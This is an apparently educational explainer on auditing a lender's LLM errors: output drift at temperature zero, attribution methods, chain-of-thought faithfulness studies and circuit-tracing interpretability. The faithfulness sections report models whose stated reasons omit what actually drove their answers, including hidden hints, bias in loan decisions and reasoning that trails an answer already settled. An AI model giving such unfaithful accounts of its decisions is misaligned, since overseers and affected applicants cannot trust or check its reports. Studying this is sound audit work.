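$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When all the runs match, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which for 16 runs is 16/19.84, or 80.6%. A model that gave the standard output only 81% of the time would still produce 16 matches in a row about 3% of the time. To raise the lower limit to 99%, a deployer would need 381 runs without a single mismatch.

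GPT-OSS-120B had 2 matches in 16, which gives an interval of 3.5% to 36%. That is far below 80.6%, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap between it and the two small models. The evidence that the 70-billion-parameter Llama is less repeatable than the small models is much weaker. It scored 12 out of 16 on the filings, and by Fisher's exact test, which the study uses for its comparisons, equally repeatable models would show a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. These calculations also assume the runs are independent, which is doubtful if one server handled them close together.

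### Size or serving?

The IBM study changed several things along with model size. Qwen ran on a local machine through the program Ollama, while the other four models ran on IBM's cloud service, watsonx. The study breaks down results by the number of simultaneous requests only for Qwen. It includes only one model above 100 billion parameters, tested on one host. Unusually, that model repeated its SQL more often at temperature 0.2 (31%) than at zero, though with 16 runs this could be chance.

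GPT-OSS-120B is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 128 experts in each expert layer and four used for each token, according to OpenAI's model documentation, *gpt oss*. The design alone is unlikely to explain the drift, because the 20-billion-parameter version has the same design with 32 experts, and IBM's summary page for the project, *Research Papers*, lists it at 100%. The page's figures need some caution because it gives 93.75% for small models on the filings, where the paper gives 100%.

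Khatchadourian and Franco blame the architecture of large models, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab. Its researchers asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, also a mixture of experts, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

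The researchers then replaced the standard kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The model's size and mixture-of-experts design had not changed, so neither makes drift unavoidable.

Small models can also give different outputs for the same prompt when a busy server runs them. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, reports tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fifty trials of one prompt at varying batch sizes gave three or four different outputs, and one of the harder tests gave 18. With batch-invariant kernels, every test gave only one distinct output.

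*Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025), a university seminar project, sent 1,000 identical requests to even smaller models, using an early batch-invariant version of the serving program vLLM. A 4-billion-parameter model gave 632 different outputs to a programming prompt. On a mathematics prompt, a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave 17 different outputs and one with 1.7 billion gave 2. The tests show that a small model on consumer graphics cards can give widely varying outputs to identical requests, but they are weak evidence against vLLM's official deterministic mode, which did not support those cards.

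*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, compared with 9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This comparison can't isolate the effect of model size either, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its model and the two models run on different systems.

Serving is therefore a better-supported cause of drift at temperature zero than model size, though size may still contribute indirectly. Large models more often need several GPUs, which adds sums whose order can vary, and few deployers can afford to run a large model on a dedicated machine. Long outputs give an early difference more room to grow. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, notes that this especially affects reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering.

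### What a deterministic mode costs

A deployer that controls its own server can now switch off most of this variation. vLLM and SGLang have adopted batch-invariant kernels, which the operator enables in SGLang with one option when starting the server. SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so outputs can be repeatable even at higher temperatures.

The main drawback of deterministic mode is that it is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds in deterministic mode, or 42 with an improved attention kernel. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% in September 2025 and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. At that time, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, and setups with more than two GPUs needed further changes.

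The slowdown can also affect customers who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and speed fell to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the ordinary kernels, then checks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes any tokens that fail. Only the requests that need determinism incur this extra work. The later *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable outputs mostly through scheduling and padding. It reports that a single batch-invariant matrix multiplication can be up to 36 times slower than the standard version, though such operations are only part of the running time.

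Speed hardly matters for a single disputed case, so the lender could run the request alone. But a deterministic rerun may not reproduce the original mistake. If the live system ran in ordinary mode, the wrong output may have depended on a batch that no longer exists, and the rerun will give one answer that may well be correct. The lender can then send the request many times under realistic load to estimate how often the error occurs. With open weights, it can also feed the saved output back through the model and look for the token where two candidates were almost tied. To be sure of reproducing mistakes exactly, it would have to run the live system in deterministic mode from the start.

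### Agents that reach the same answer by different routes

Khatchadourian's 2026 studies extend the IBM work to agents, which call tools before they decide. *Replayable Financial Agents* used 50 invented compliance alerts and 50 invented data problems. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same decision in all eight runs on every alert and on 94% of the data problems. GPT-OSS-20B was consistent on 86% of the alerts and 84% of the data problems, although the IBM page lists it at 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 was consistent on 82% and 84%, but over only three runs.

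This measure depends heavily on the number of runs. If a system gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%. The test was therefore harder for the local models than for Claude. The local models also ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while Claude used its provider's default, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of model size.

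In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two newer hosted models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on similar cases, running each case three times per model. On average, 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions and 94% of Claude's matched the model's most common decision for the case. Agreement fell to 52% and 45% when the comparison also included every tool call, with its inputs and results. In one case, Claude looked up earlier fixes for a data error. In one run, its search term found nothing, while the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases. Claude decided to escalate the problem to a person in all three runs.

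With that kind of variation, a lender could refuse the same applicant twice on different evidence and owe a different explanation each time. Two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, repeated both their decisions and their tool calls exactly in every case Khatchadourian could score. However, their task required the same four lookups every time, so they had much less room to vary.

Incomplete logs can hide such differences. Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs, and the measured agreement stayed perfect because the same calls were missing from every repeat. Comparing the log with a second record, made as each tool finished, revealed all the deletions.

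### What an API customer cannot pin down

A deployer that uses a closed model through an API can save its prompts, passages and outputs, but it controls few of the other conditions. Some models do not accept temperature zero. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) had to run OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 1.0, the lowest value the API allowed at the time, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found no way to adjust the temperature. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a request with temperature zero was sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The request returned a normal answer and no error, but the model had used its default temperature. A deployer's log of such a request would record the wrong temperature.

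Seeds are not always available. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* used none, and notes that Anthropic's API has no equivalent of OpenAI's seed setting. It also warns that a provider can update its service without changing the model name, so the same name does not guarantee the same results. Khatchadourian could not verify which weights had handled each of his requests, or whether an answer came from a cache. Customers normally cannot see the batch size, kernels or hardware either.

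The customer can then estimate how often the error occurs by sending the saved prompt a few hundred times and reporting the share of wrong answers with a confidence interval. If the error never recurs, only the provider's records could show whether the original was a rare event or the provider has since changed something.

### Repeatable and wrong

Khatchadourian and Franco say that they measured repeatability, not correctness. A model that mislabels savings transfers as loan repayments in every run would score 100% on their test.

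In a real example from *DFAH-Bench*, the 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 had to compare pairs of financial records under a rule that any difference of 1,000 cents or more must go to a person. One pair differed by 2,000 cents, but in all three runs the model chose to investigate the difference instead of sending it to a person.

Another experiment in the same study compared two AI checks on a banking assistant's proposed actions. Each check had to allow an action, block it or send it for review, and each ran three times on 108 invented cases. The first check repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time but followed the bank's rules in 54.5% of its answers. The second repeated its verdict 93.1% of the time and followed the rules in 82.6% of its answers. The first check gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 46 cases, compared with 9 for the second.

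For high-stakes decisions, Khatchadourian and Franco suggest acting only when several runs agree. This would catch many errors caused by drift, but it would have missed Granite's mistake because all three runs agreed.

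## Explaining an output without opening the model

Once the lender can reproduce a wrong label, it has to find the cause. Two common methods need no access to the model's internals. The lender can change the input and measure which words affect the answer, or it can ask the model to explain its answer. Both methods produce explanations that a loan officer can read, but those explanations can be wrong.

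### Scoring the words in the input

*Input attribution* gives each word a score for how much it contributed to one output. The simplest version, *occlusion*, deletes one word at a time and reruns the model. The score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original label, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, write as

$$\mathrm{Imp}(w_i; x) = P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\hat y \mid x_{-i})$$

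where *x* is the full text, *ŷ* is the label the model gave it, and *x*₋ᵢ is the text without word *i*.

Suppose a bank record reads "Standing order pays 500 to Northway Savings", and the lender's model labels it a loan repayment with a probability of 0.81. With invented numbers, occlusion might give:

| Deleted word | Probability of "loan repayment" without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.74 | 0.07 |
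| order | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| pays | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Northway | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Savings | 0.88 | −0.07 |

"Northway" has by far the highest score. Perhaps a loan company has a similar name, which an engineer could test by replacing "Northway" with another bank's name. "Savings" has a negative score because removing it makes the model more confident in the wrong label, so the word pushed the model towards the right answer, but too weakly.

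Occlusion can underrate words that carry the same information. "Standing" and "order" each have low scores, but suppose deleting both lowers the probability by 0.40, to 0.41. Either word alone was enough to keep the probability high, so deleting one at a time hid their effect.

SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, deals with this by measuring what a word adds to every possible combination of the other words:

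$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* words, *S* is a combination that leaves out word *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the label when the text contains only the words in *S*. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the words could be added.

A simple example applies the formula to "Standing" and "order" alone and keeps the other five words in place. "Standing" adds 0.07 if "order" is present (0.81 − 0.74) and 0.37 if it is absent (0.78 − 0.41), so its score is the average, 0.22. The same calculation gives "order" 0.18. The two scores add up to 0.40, the full effect of the pair. An exact calculation for every word needs all the combinations of words, and there are 128 for seven words and more than a billion for thirty, so in practice SHAP software estimates the scores from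 a sample.

*Integrated gradients* works differently. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes. The method starts from a neutral baseline, such as a text with blank embeddings, moves towards the real text in small steps, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

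In this formula, *xᵢ* is one number in a token's embedding, *x′ᵢ* is its baseline value, *F* is the probability of the label, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. A token's score is the sum of the formula's values for all the numbers in its embedding. The number of steps does not depend on the length of the text, so the method is practical for long documents, but the scores depend on the choice of baseline.

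Only integrated gradients needs the weights. Occlusion and SHAP need the probability of each label, which closed models do not always return, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues note in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). Without those probabilities, a customer would have to rerun each altered text many times and count the labels. With open weights, an engineer can also score the model's internal features instead of the input words, which the next section covers.

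### Plausible, stable or faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing. Researchers test this by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing them with explanations people wrote. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that the result depends on the rater, since a layperson may accept medical language that a doctor would recognise as nonsense. They also cite evidence that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong, which can make errors harder to spot.

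An explanation is *stable* if it changes little when the input changes in ways that should not matter. The lender could misspell "Standing" and check whether "Northway" still has the highest score.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation is *faithful* to what caused the output by adding something to the input and checking whether the explanation mentions the addition if, and only if, it changed the decision. For attribution scores, a common test is to delete the highest-scoring words together and see whether the label changes. This test is nearly circular for occlusion, which chose those words by deleting them. Replacing "Northway" with another name would be a better check.

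Tests that remove words can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that some models still predict a film review's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment is removed, and that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer. Outputs vary between runs, so a deployer should repeat each test before attributing a changed answer to the missing word.

### Stability in small and large models

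Zhang and colleagues at Workday, a business software company, measured how stable occlusion scores were in six models. Two were *encoders*, BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once and are often used by companies to label it. The other four were *decoders*, the kind of model behind chatbots.

The team took 200 texts from each of three datasets of reviews and news stories, and altered each text in 18 ways. They swapped letters, deleted or shuffled words, replaced words with synonyms, or translated the text into German and back. They then checked whether the highest-scoring word had changed.

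| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Top word changed, label did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.11 billion | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.125 billion | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The last column covers only the texts whose label stayed the same. Both encoders kept the same label for more than 99% of the altered texts, but their explanations changed for 47%. Workday encountered this problem in its work on personnel and financial compliance cases, where auditors objected that correcting a typo could change the reason given for a risk flag.

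Among the decoders, the rate fell from an average of 14.9% for the two smallest models to 8.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a relative improvement of 44%. The trend appears in both families, though only one model had 70 billion parameters.

The larger gap, between encoders and decoders, is harder to interpret. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the gap also comes from tests that damaged the text. Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for encoders and 20% for decoders. Using synonyms or back-translation, which mostly preserve meaning, changed it in about 3% of cases for encoders and 2% for decoders.

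A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A program that always highlighted the first word of a text would be almost perfectly stable but explain nothing about the model's output. In the bank record, occlusion could give "Standing" and "order" low scores on every run, although together they account for 0.40 of the probability.

The way the study breaks ties could also make confident models look more stable. If deleting any single word leaves a confident model's probability unchanged, all the words have the same score. Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so the "top" word might stay the same for a reason unrelated to the model's decision. Restricting the analysis to unchanged labels does not rule this out.

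The extra stability is also expensive. By the study's estimate, explaining an output from the 70-billion-parameter model costs about ten times as much as explaining one from a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, and 636 times as much as explaining one from an encoder.

### Reasons the model gives

A model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Text written before the answer is called a *chain of thought*, and reasoning models write long ones. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can affect the answer. Reasons written after the answer cannot have affected it, but they might still correctly describe how the model reached it.

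Siegel and colleagues distinguish *causal* faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which means that the text describes what influenced the decision. Studies of model size have tested both, which is one reason their results appear to conflict.

There is reason to doubt either kind of text. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, without access to a record of how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the lender should test the model with the same prompt it uses in live decisions.

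### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

The best-known evidence in favour of smaller models comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic. They cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of people owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so in that case the answer depended on the written reasoning.

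For a model with 175 billion parameters, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues compared answers with and without a chain of thought in models from 0.81 to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of eight tasks, and more often than any other model on six. They suggested that less capable models may be preferable where faithful reasoning matters. However, their measure has a weakness, because written reasoning could accurately describe a decision even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

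In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size test on three other model families and found a second problem. Some small models tended to pick the same letter whatever order the options were in, which the test counted as not relying on their reasoning. After the researchers corrected for this, the unfaithfulness score rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so it may mostly reflect how good a model is at the task. Even with the correction, larger Llama 2 models relied less on their reasoning than smaller ones.

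*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) reports almost the opposite result. Xin had models track four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the answer followed the error. It did so 16–18% of the time for Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% of the time for those with 14 billion.

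Part of that increase reflects ability, because a model that cannot track the letters cannot carry an error forward. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's own steps were correct before the edit. On those problems, the smallest Qwen3 models followed the error 39–44% of the time, still far less than the largest.

The task explains much of the difference from Lanham and colleagues' result. Without written steps, none of the capable models beat chance on problems with four or more swaps, so they had to use the steps. Many of the questions in the 2023 study were easy enough for a large model to answer without them. Xin tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and a much larger one might manage more swaps without written steps.

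The effect of difficulty also appears in large reasoning models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted such models partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On general exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) could often give its eventual answer near the start, while its written reasoning still read as undecided. On graduate-level science questions, its early answers improved at about the same pace as the written reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B, the mismatch between early answers and written reasoning shrank by only about half on the harder questions.

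Boppana and colleagues also tested models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a model's answer from its activations, they found that these smaller models generally settled on an answer later than DeepSeek-R1 did on the same exam questions. The smaller models were also trained differently, so size may not be the only cause.

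These results are consistent with each other if models rely on written steps mainly when they cannot answer without them. If so, the lender learns less from the chain of thought when a large model labels one simple payment than when it works out twelve months of income from hundreds of entries.

### Do stated reasons describe the decision?

Larger models did better in the broadest test of how faithful models' explanations are. Siegel and colleagues studied 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on questions about everyday situations. They inserted an adjective or adverb into a question and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the model's explanation mentioned the new word.

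In one case, researchers asked a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. The text described him sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The model first assigned a probability of 99.8% to "cannot tell". When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to "yes". Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implied he was outdoors, with no mention of "greyish".

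An earlier version of the test counted only how often explanations mentioned influential words, so a model could score perfectly by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues used measures that also penalise mentions of words that had no effect. One is the correlation

$$\phi = \mathrm{corr}(I, E)$$

where *I* is 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and *E* is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it does not. Within each family, larger models were more faithful.

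Siegel and colleagues warn that these were ordinary common-sense questions, where the true reason for an answer is usually acceptable. Unacceptable reasons are a greater concern for a lender. They cite tests of eight leading models on decisions such as hiring and loan approval. Gender, race, religion and the formality of an applicant's writing affected the models' decisions without appearing in their explanations.

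*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong effect of model size. The researchers asked ten Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to edit a text just enough to reverse their own answer. They then showed each model its edited text to see whether its answer changed. On average, each doubling in size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. The test measures a model's skill at editing as well as its knowledge of its own decisions.

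Some explanations looked better without being more faithful. When prompted to identify the key evidence before editing, models made smaller edits that matched human explanations more closely, but those edits reversed the answer less often.

The advantage of size seems to fade among more capable models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. Five other models predicted how each tested model would answer a similar case, such as a patient with the same symptoms but a different age, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

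$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

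A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from another model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This small difference is evidence that a model's reasons are more than plausible guesses an outsider could have made.

Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men.

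### Hints that models leave out

In a 2025 study of reasoning models, Anthropic researchers added a hint to exam questions, such as a supposed answer key, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo 3.1, differed by almost 25 percentage points, so training mattered. The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those that cited an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

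Young found almost no relationship with size when measured by active parameters, the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token (R² = 0.07). By total size, the five models above 100 billion parameters average about 80% in Young's figures, while the six smaller models with known sizes average about 64%. This gap is weak evidence that size itself helps, because the models come from different developers, but it doesn't support the idea that smaller models are more open about their reasons.

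The design of the test can change scores by more than that gap. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 75% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledgement. The company hosting the model may also have updated it between the two studies.

By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87% of their reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If a provider returns only the final answer, its customers may miss most of these admissions.

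Other studies also found mixed results. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which tested chains of thought by intervening inside models, found that larger models in a family were generally more faithful. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on both the model and the dataset. A lender therefore has to test the model on its own loan applications instead of relying on a faithfulness score from someone else's benchmark.

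### What belongs in an audit file

The most useful record is a test that someone else can repeat. A claim that the model made an error because of the word "Northway" is hard to check. A record showing that replacing "Northway" with another bank's name changed the label in 47 of 50 reruns is much better evidence, if the file also includes the original text, the replacement, the model version and every output. For attribution scores, the lender should record the method, the baseline and the rule for ties, because changing any of these can change which word ranks highest.

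The reasons a model gives for its output are text it generated, and they are a useful source of ideas to test. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating them as arguments for a person to evaluate. If a model working without a scorecard declines a loan application and cites irregular income, a loan officer can check the bank records and an engineer can rerun the application with regular income. If the model still declines it, sending the applicant that reason would be risky under Regulation B.

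A reason that passes this test may still be only one of several that the lender has to give. Mayne and colleagues caution that their score describes typical behaviour and may give too little assurance where a single failure is serious. Stability results are evidence that small edits rarely change the explanation, and they belong in the file under a separate heading from faithfulness.

An explanation that leaves out a factor is very poor evidence that the model ignored it. To support a claim that the model does not use applicants' sex, the lender would have to take many files, change the names, titles and other details that reveal sex, and report how often the decision changed.

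## Tracing a wrong output through the model's internals

If the label becomes correct when the lender replaces "Northway" with another bank's name, the lender knows which word led to the mistake. It still does not know why the model treats a savings bank like a loan company, or which other names would have the same effect. A deployer that has the model's weights can look for the answers in its activations.

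The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ as little as possible, one with the wrong output and one with the right output.
2. Copy activations from one run into the other to find the layers where the difference matters.
3. Translate the activations at those layers into features that a person can label.
4. Map how the features affect each other and the output.
5. Change the features in the original model and check that the output changes as the map predicts.
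6. Repeat the test on cases that played no part in the investigation.

### Measuring the gap between two answers

Suppose the engineer copies the record "Standing order pays 500 to Northway Savings" and changes "Northway" to "Eastfield" in the copy. The model labels the original a loan repayment and the copy a transfer to savings. The two names should have the same number of tokens, so that every other word has the same position in both records.

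The engineer also needs a measure that shows partial progress, because a change inside the model may bring it closer to the right label without tipping it over. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of four models with up to about 1.7 billion parameters, uses the margin

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(c) - \mathrm{logit}(w)$$

where *c* is the correct token, *w* is the wrong one, and a logit is a token's score before softmax. A positive margin means that the correct token is ahead.

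With invented scores, the "Northway" record might give 4.4 for "savings" and 6.2 for "loan", a margin of −1.8. The "Eastfield" record might give 6.6 and 3.9, a margin of +2.7. The engineer has to explain the difference of 4.5 between the two margins.

### Locating the difference by patching

*Patching* means replacing an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in another run, then letting the rest of the model compute as usual. The engineer reruns the "Northway" record, inserts one piece of the "Eastfield" run at a time, and calculates how much of the gap each piece closes:

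$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{wrong}}}{m_{\text{right}} - m_{\text{wrong}}}$$

In a 32-layer model, patching the residual stream at two positions might give these results:

| Patched activations | Margin | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.8 | 0% |
| After layer 4, at the bank's name | +2.6 | 98% |
| After layer 12, at the bank's name | +2.3 | 91% |
| After layer 20, at the bank's name | −1.5 | 7% |
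| After layer 12, at the last token | −1.7 | 2% |
| After layer 20, at the last token | +2.1 | 87% |

Up to layer 12, the information that affects the label is still at the bank's name. By layer 20, it is at the last token, where the model produces the label. Attention heads between those layers must have moved it, since only attention carries information from one position to another.

The first row of results after "None" is not very informative, because patching an early layer at the name is almost the same as typing a different name. The engineer therefore patches smaller parts. If replacing only the output of layer 9's MLP at the name raises the margin to +0.9, this closes 60% of the gap, since (0.9 + 1.8)/4.5 = 0.6. Layer 9 is then a good place to look more closely.

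### Reading the features at that layer

Patching locates the difference but does not reveal what the model represents there. Layer 9's MLP has thousands of neurons, and many respond to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of these tools from Google, define its encoder and decoder as

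$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the list of activations at one position. The encoder turns it into a much longer list, *f*(*x*), with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The function *σ* sets an entry to zero if it falls below a threshold the network learned for that feature. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its feature's direction and adds the results to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*.

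Training adjusts the matrices *W*, the offsets *b* and the thresholds to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second counts the active features and charges a penalty *λ* for each.

A small example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose there are two activations, (2.5, 1.75), and a feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6). With an entry of 3.05, that feature gives (2.44, 1.83), and the squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. A second feature could remove this error. But if each active feature adds *λ* = 0.02 to the loss, the loss is 0.03 with one feature and 0.04 with two, so training favours one feature and leaves the error. If that error contained something that affected the model's output, the engineer would not see it among the features.

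Training does not label the features, so researchers write labels after reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly, or have a language model do this. McDougall and colleagues check such labels by giving a model the label and a shuffled set of texts, then asking it which texts activate the feature. Features that were active less often tended to get better scores.

Suppose one feature at layer 9 has an activation of 4.0 on "Northway" and 0.3 on "Eastfield", and the texts that activate it most are about payday loans and consumer credit. The engineer can then hypothesize that the model represents Northway as a consumer lender.

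### Mapping the path to the output

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not the computation that produced them. A *transcoder* learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using similar sparse features. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders to build *attribution graphs*, which map the steps behind one output. The researchers first build a replacement model in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. For the prompt under study, they then fix the attention patterns at their actual values and add error terms that correct the replacement model's mistakes, so that it gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

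With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the activation of the source feature *s* and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target *t*. The target's total input is the sum of these effects. In the lender's case, a "loan repayment" feature might receive 2.0 from the "consumer lender" feature (an activation of 4.0 times a connection of 0.5), 0.6 from "standing order", −0.4 from "savings" and 0.3 from an error term. The total is 2.5, and most of it comes from the model's representation of Northway as a lender.

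Real graphs are far larger and can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, but also reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. In one example, the standard setting left 55 nodes, while a more cautious one left 236 and explained more.

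The method takes attention as given, so the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they moved it. If the fault were a head that gave too much weight to "Northway" and too little to "Savings", the engineer could easily miss it.

Cross-layer features can also make a computation look shorter than it was. For a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and then named Copenhagen, a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide steps the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true computation was known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum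 of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. Common penalties for using many features favoured this substitution.

### Testing the explanation in the original model

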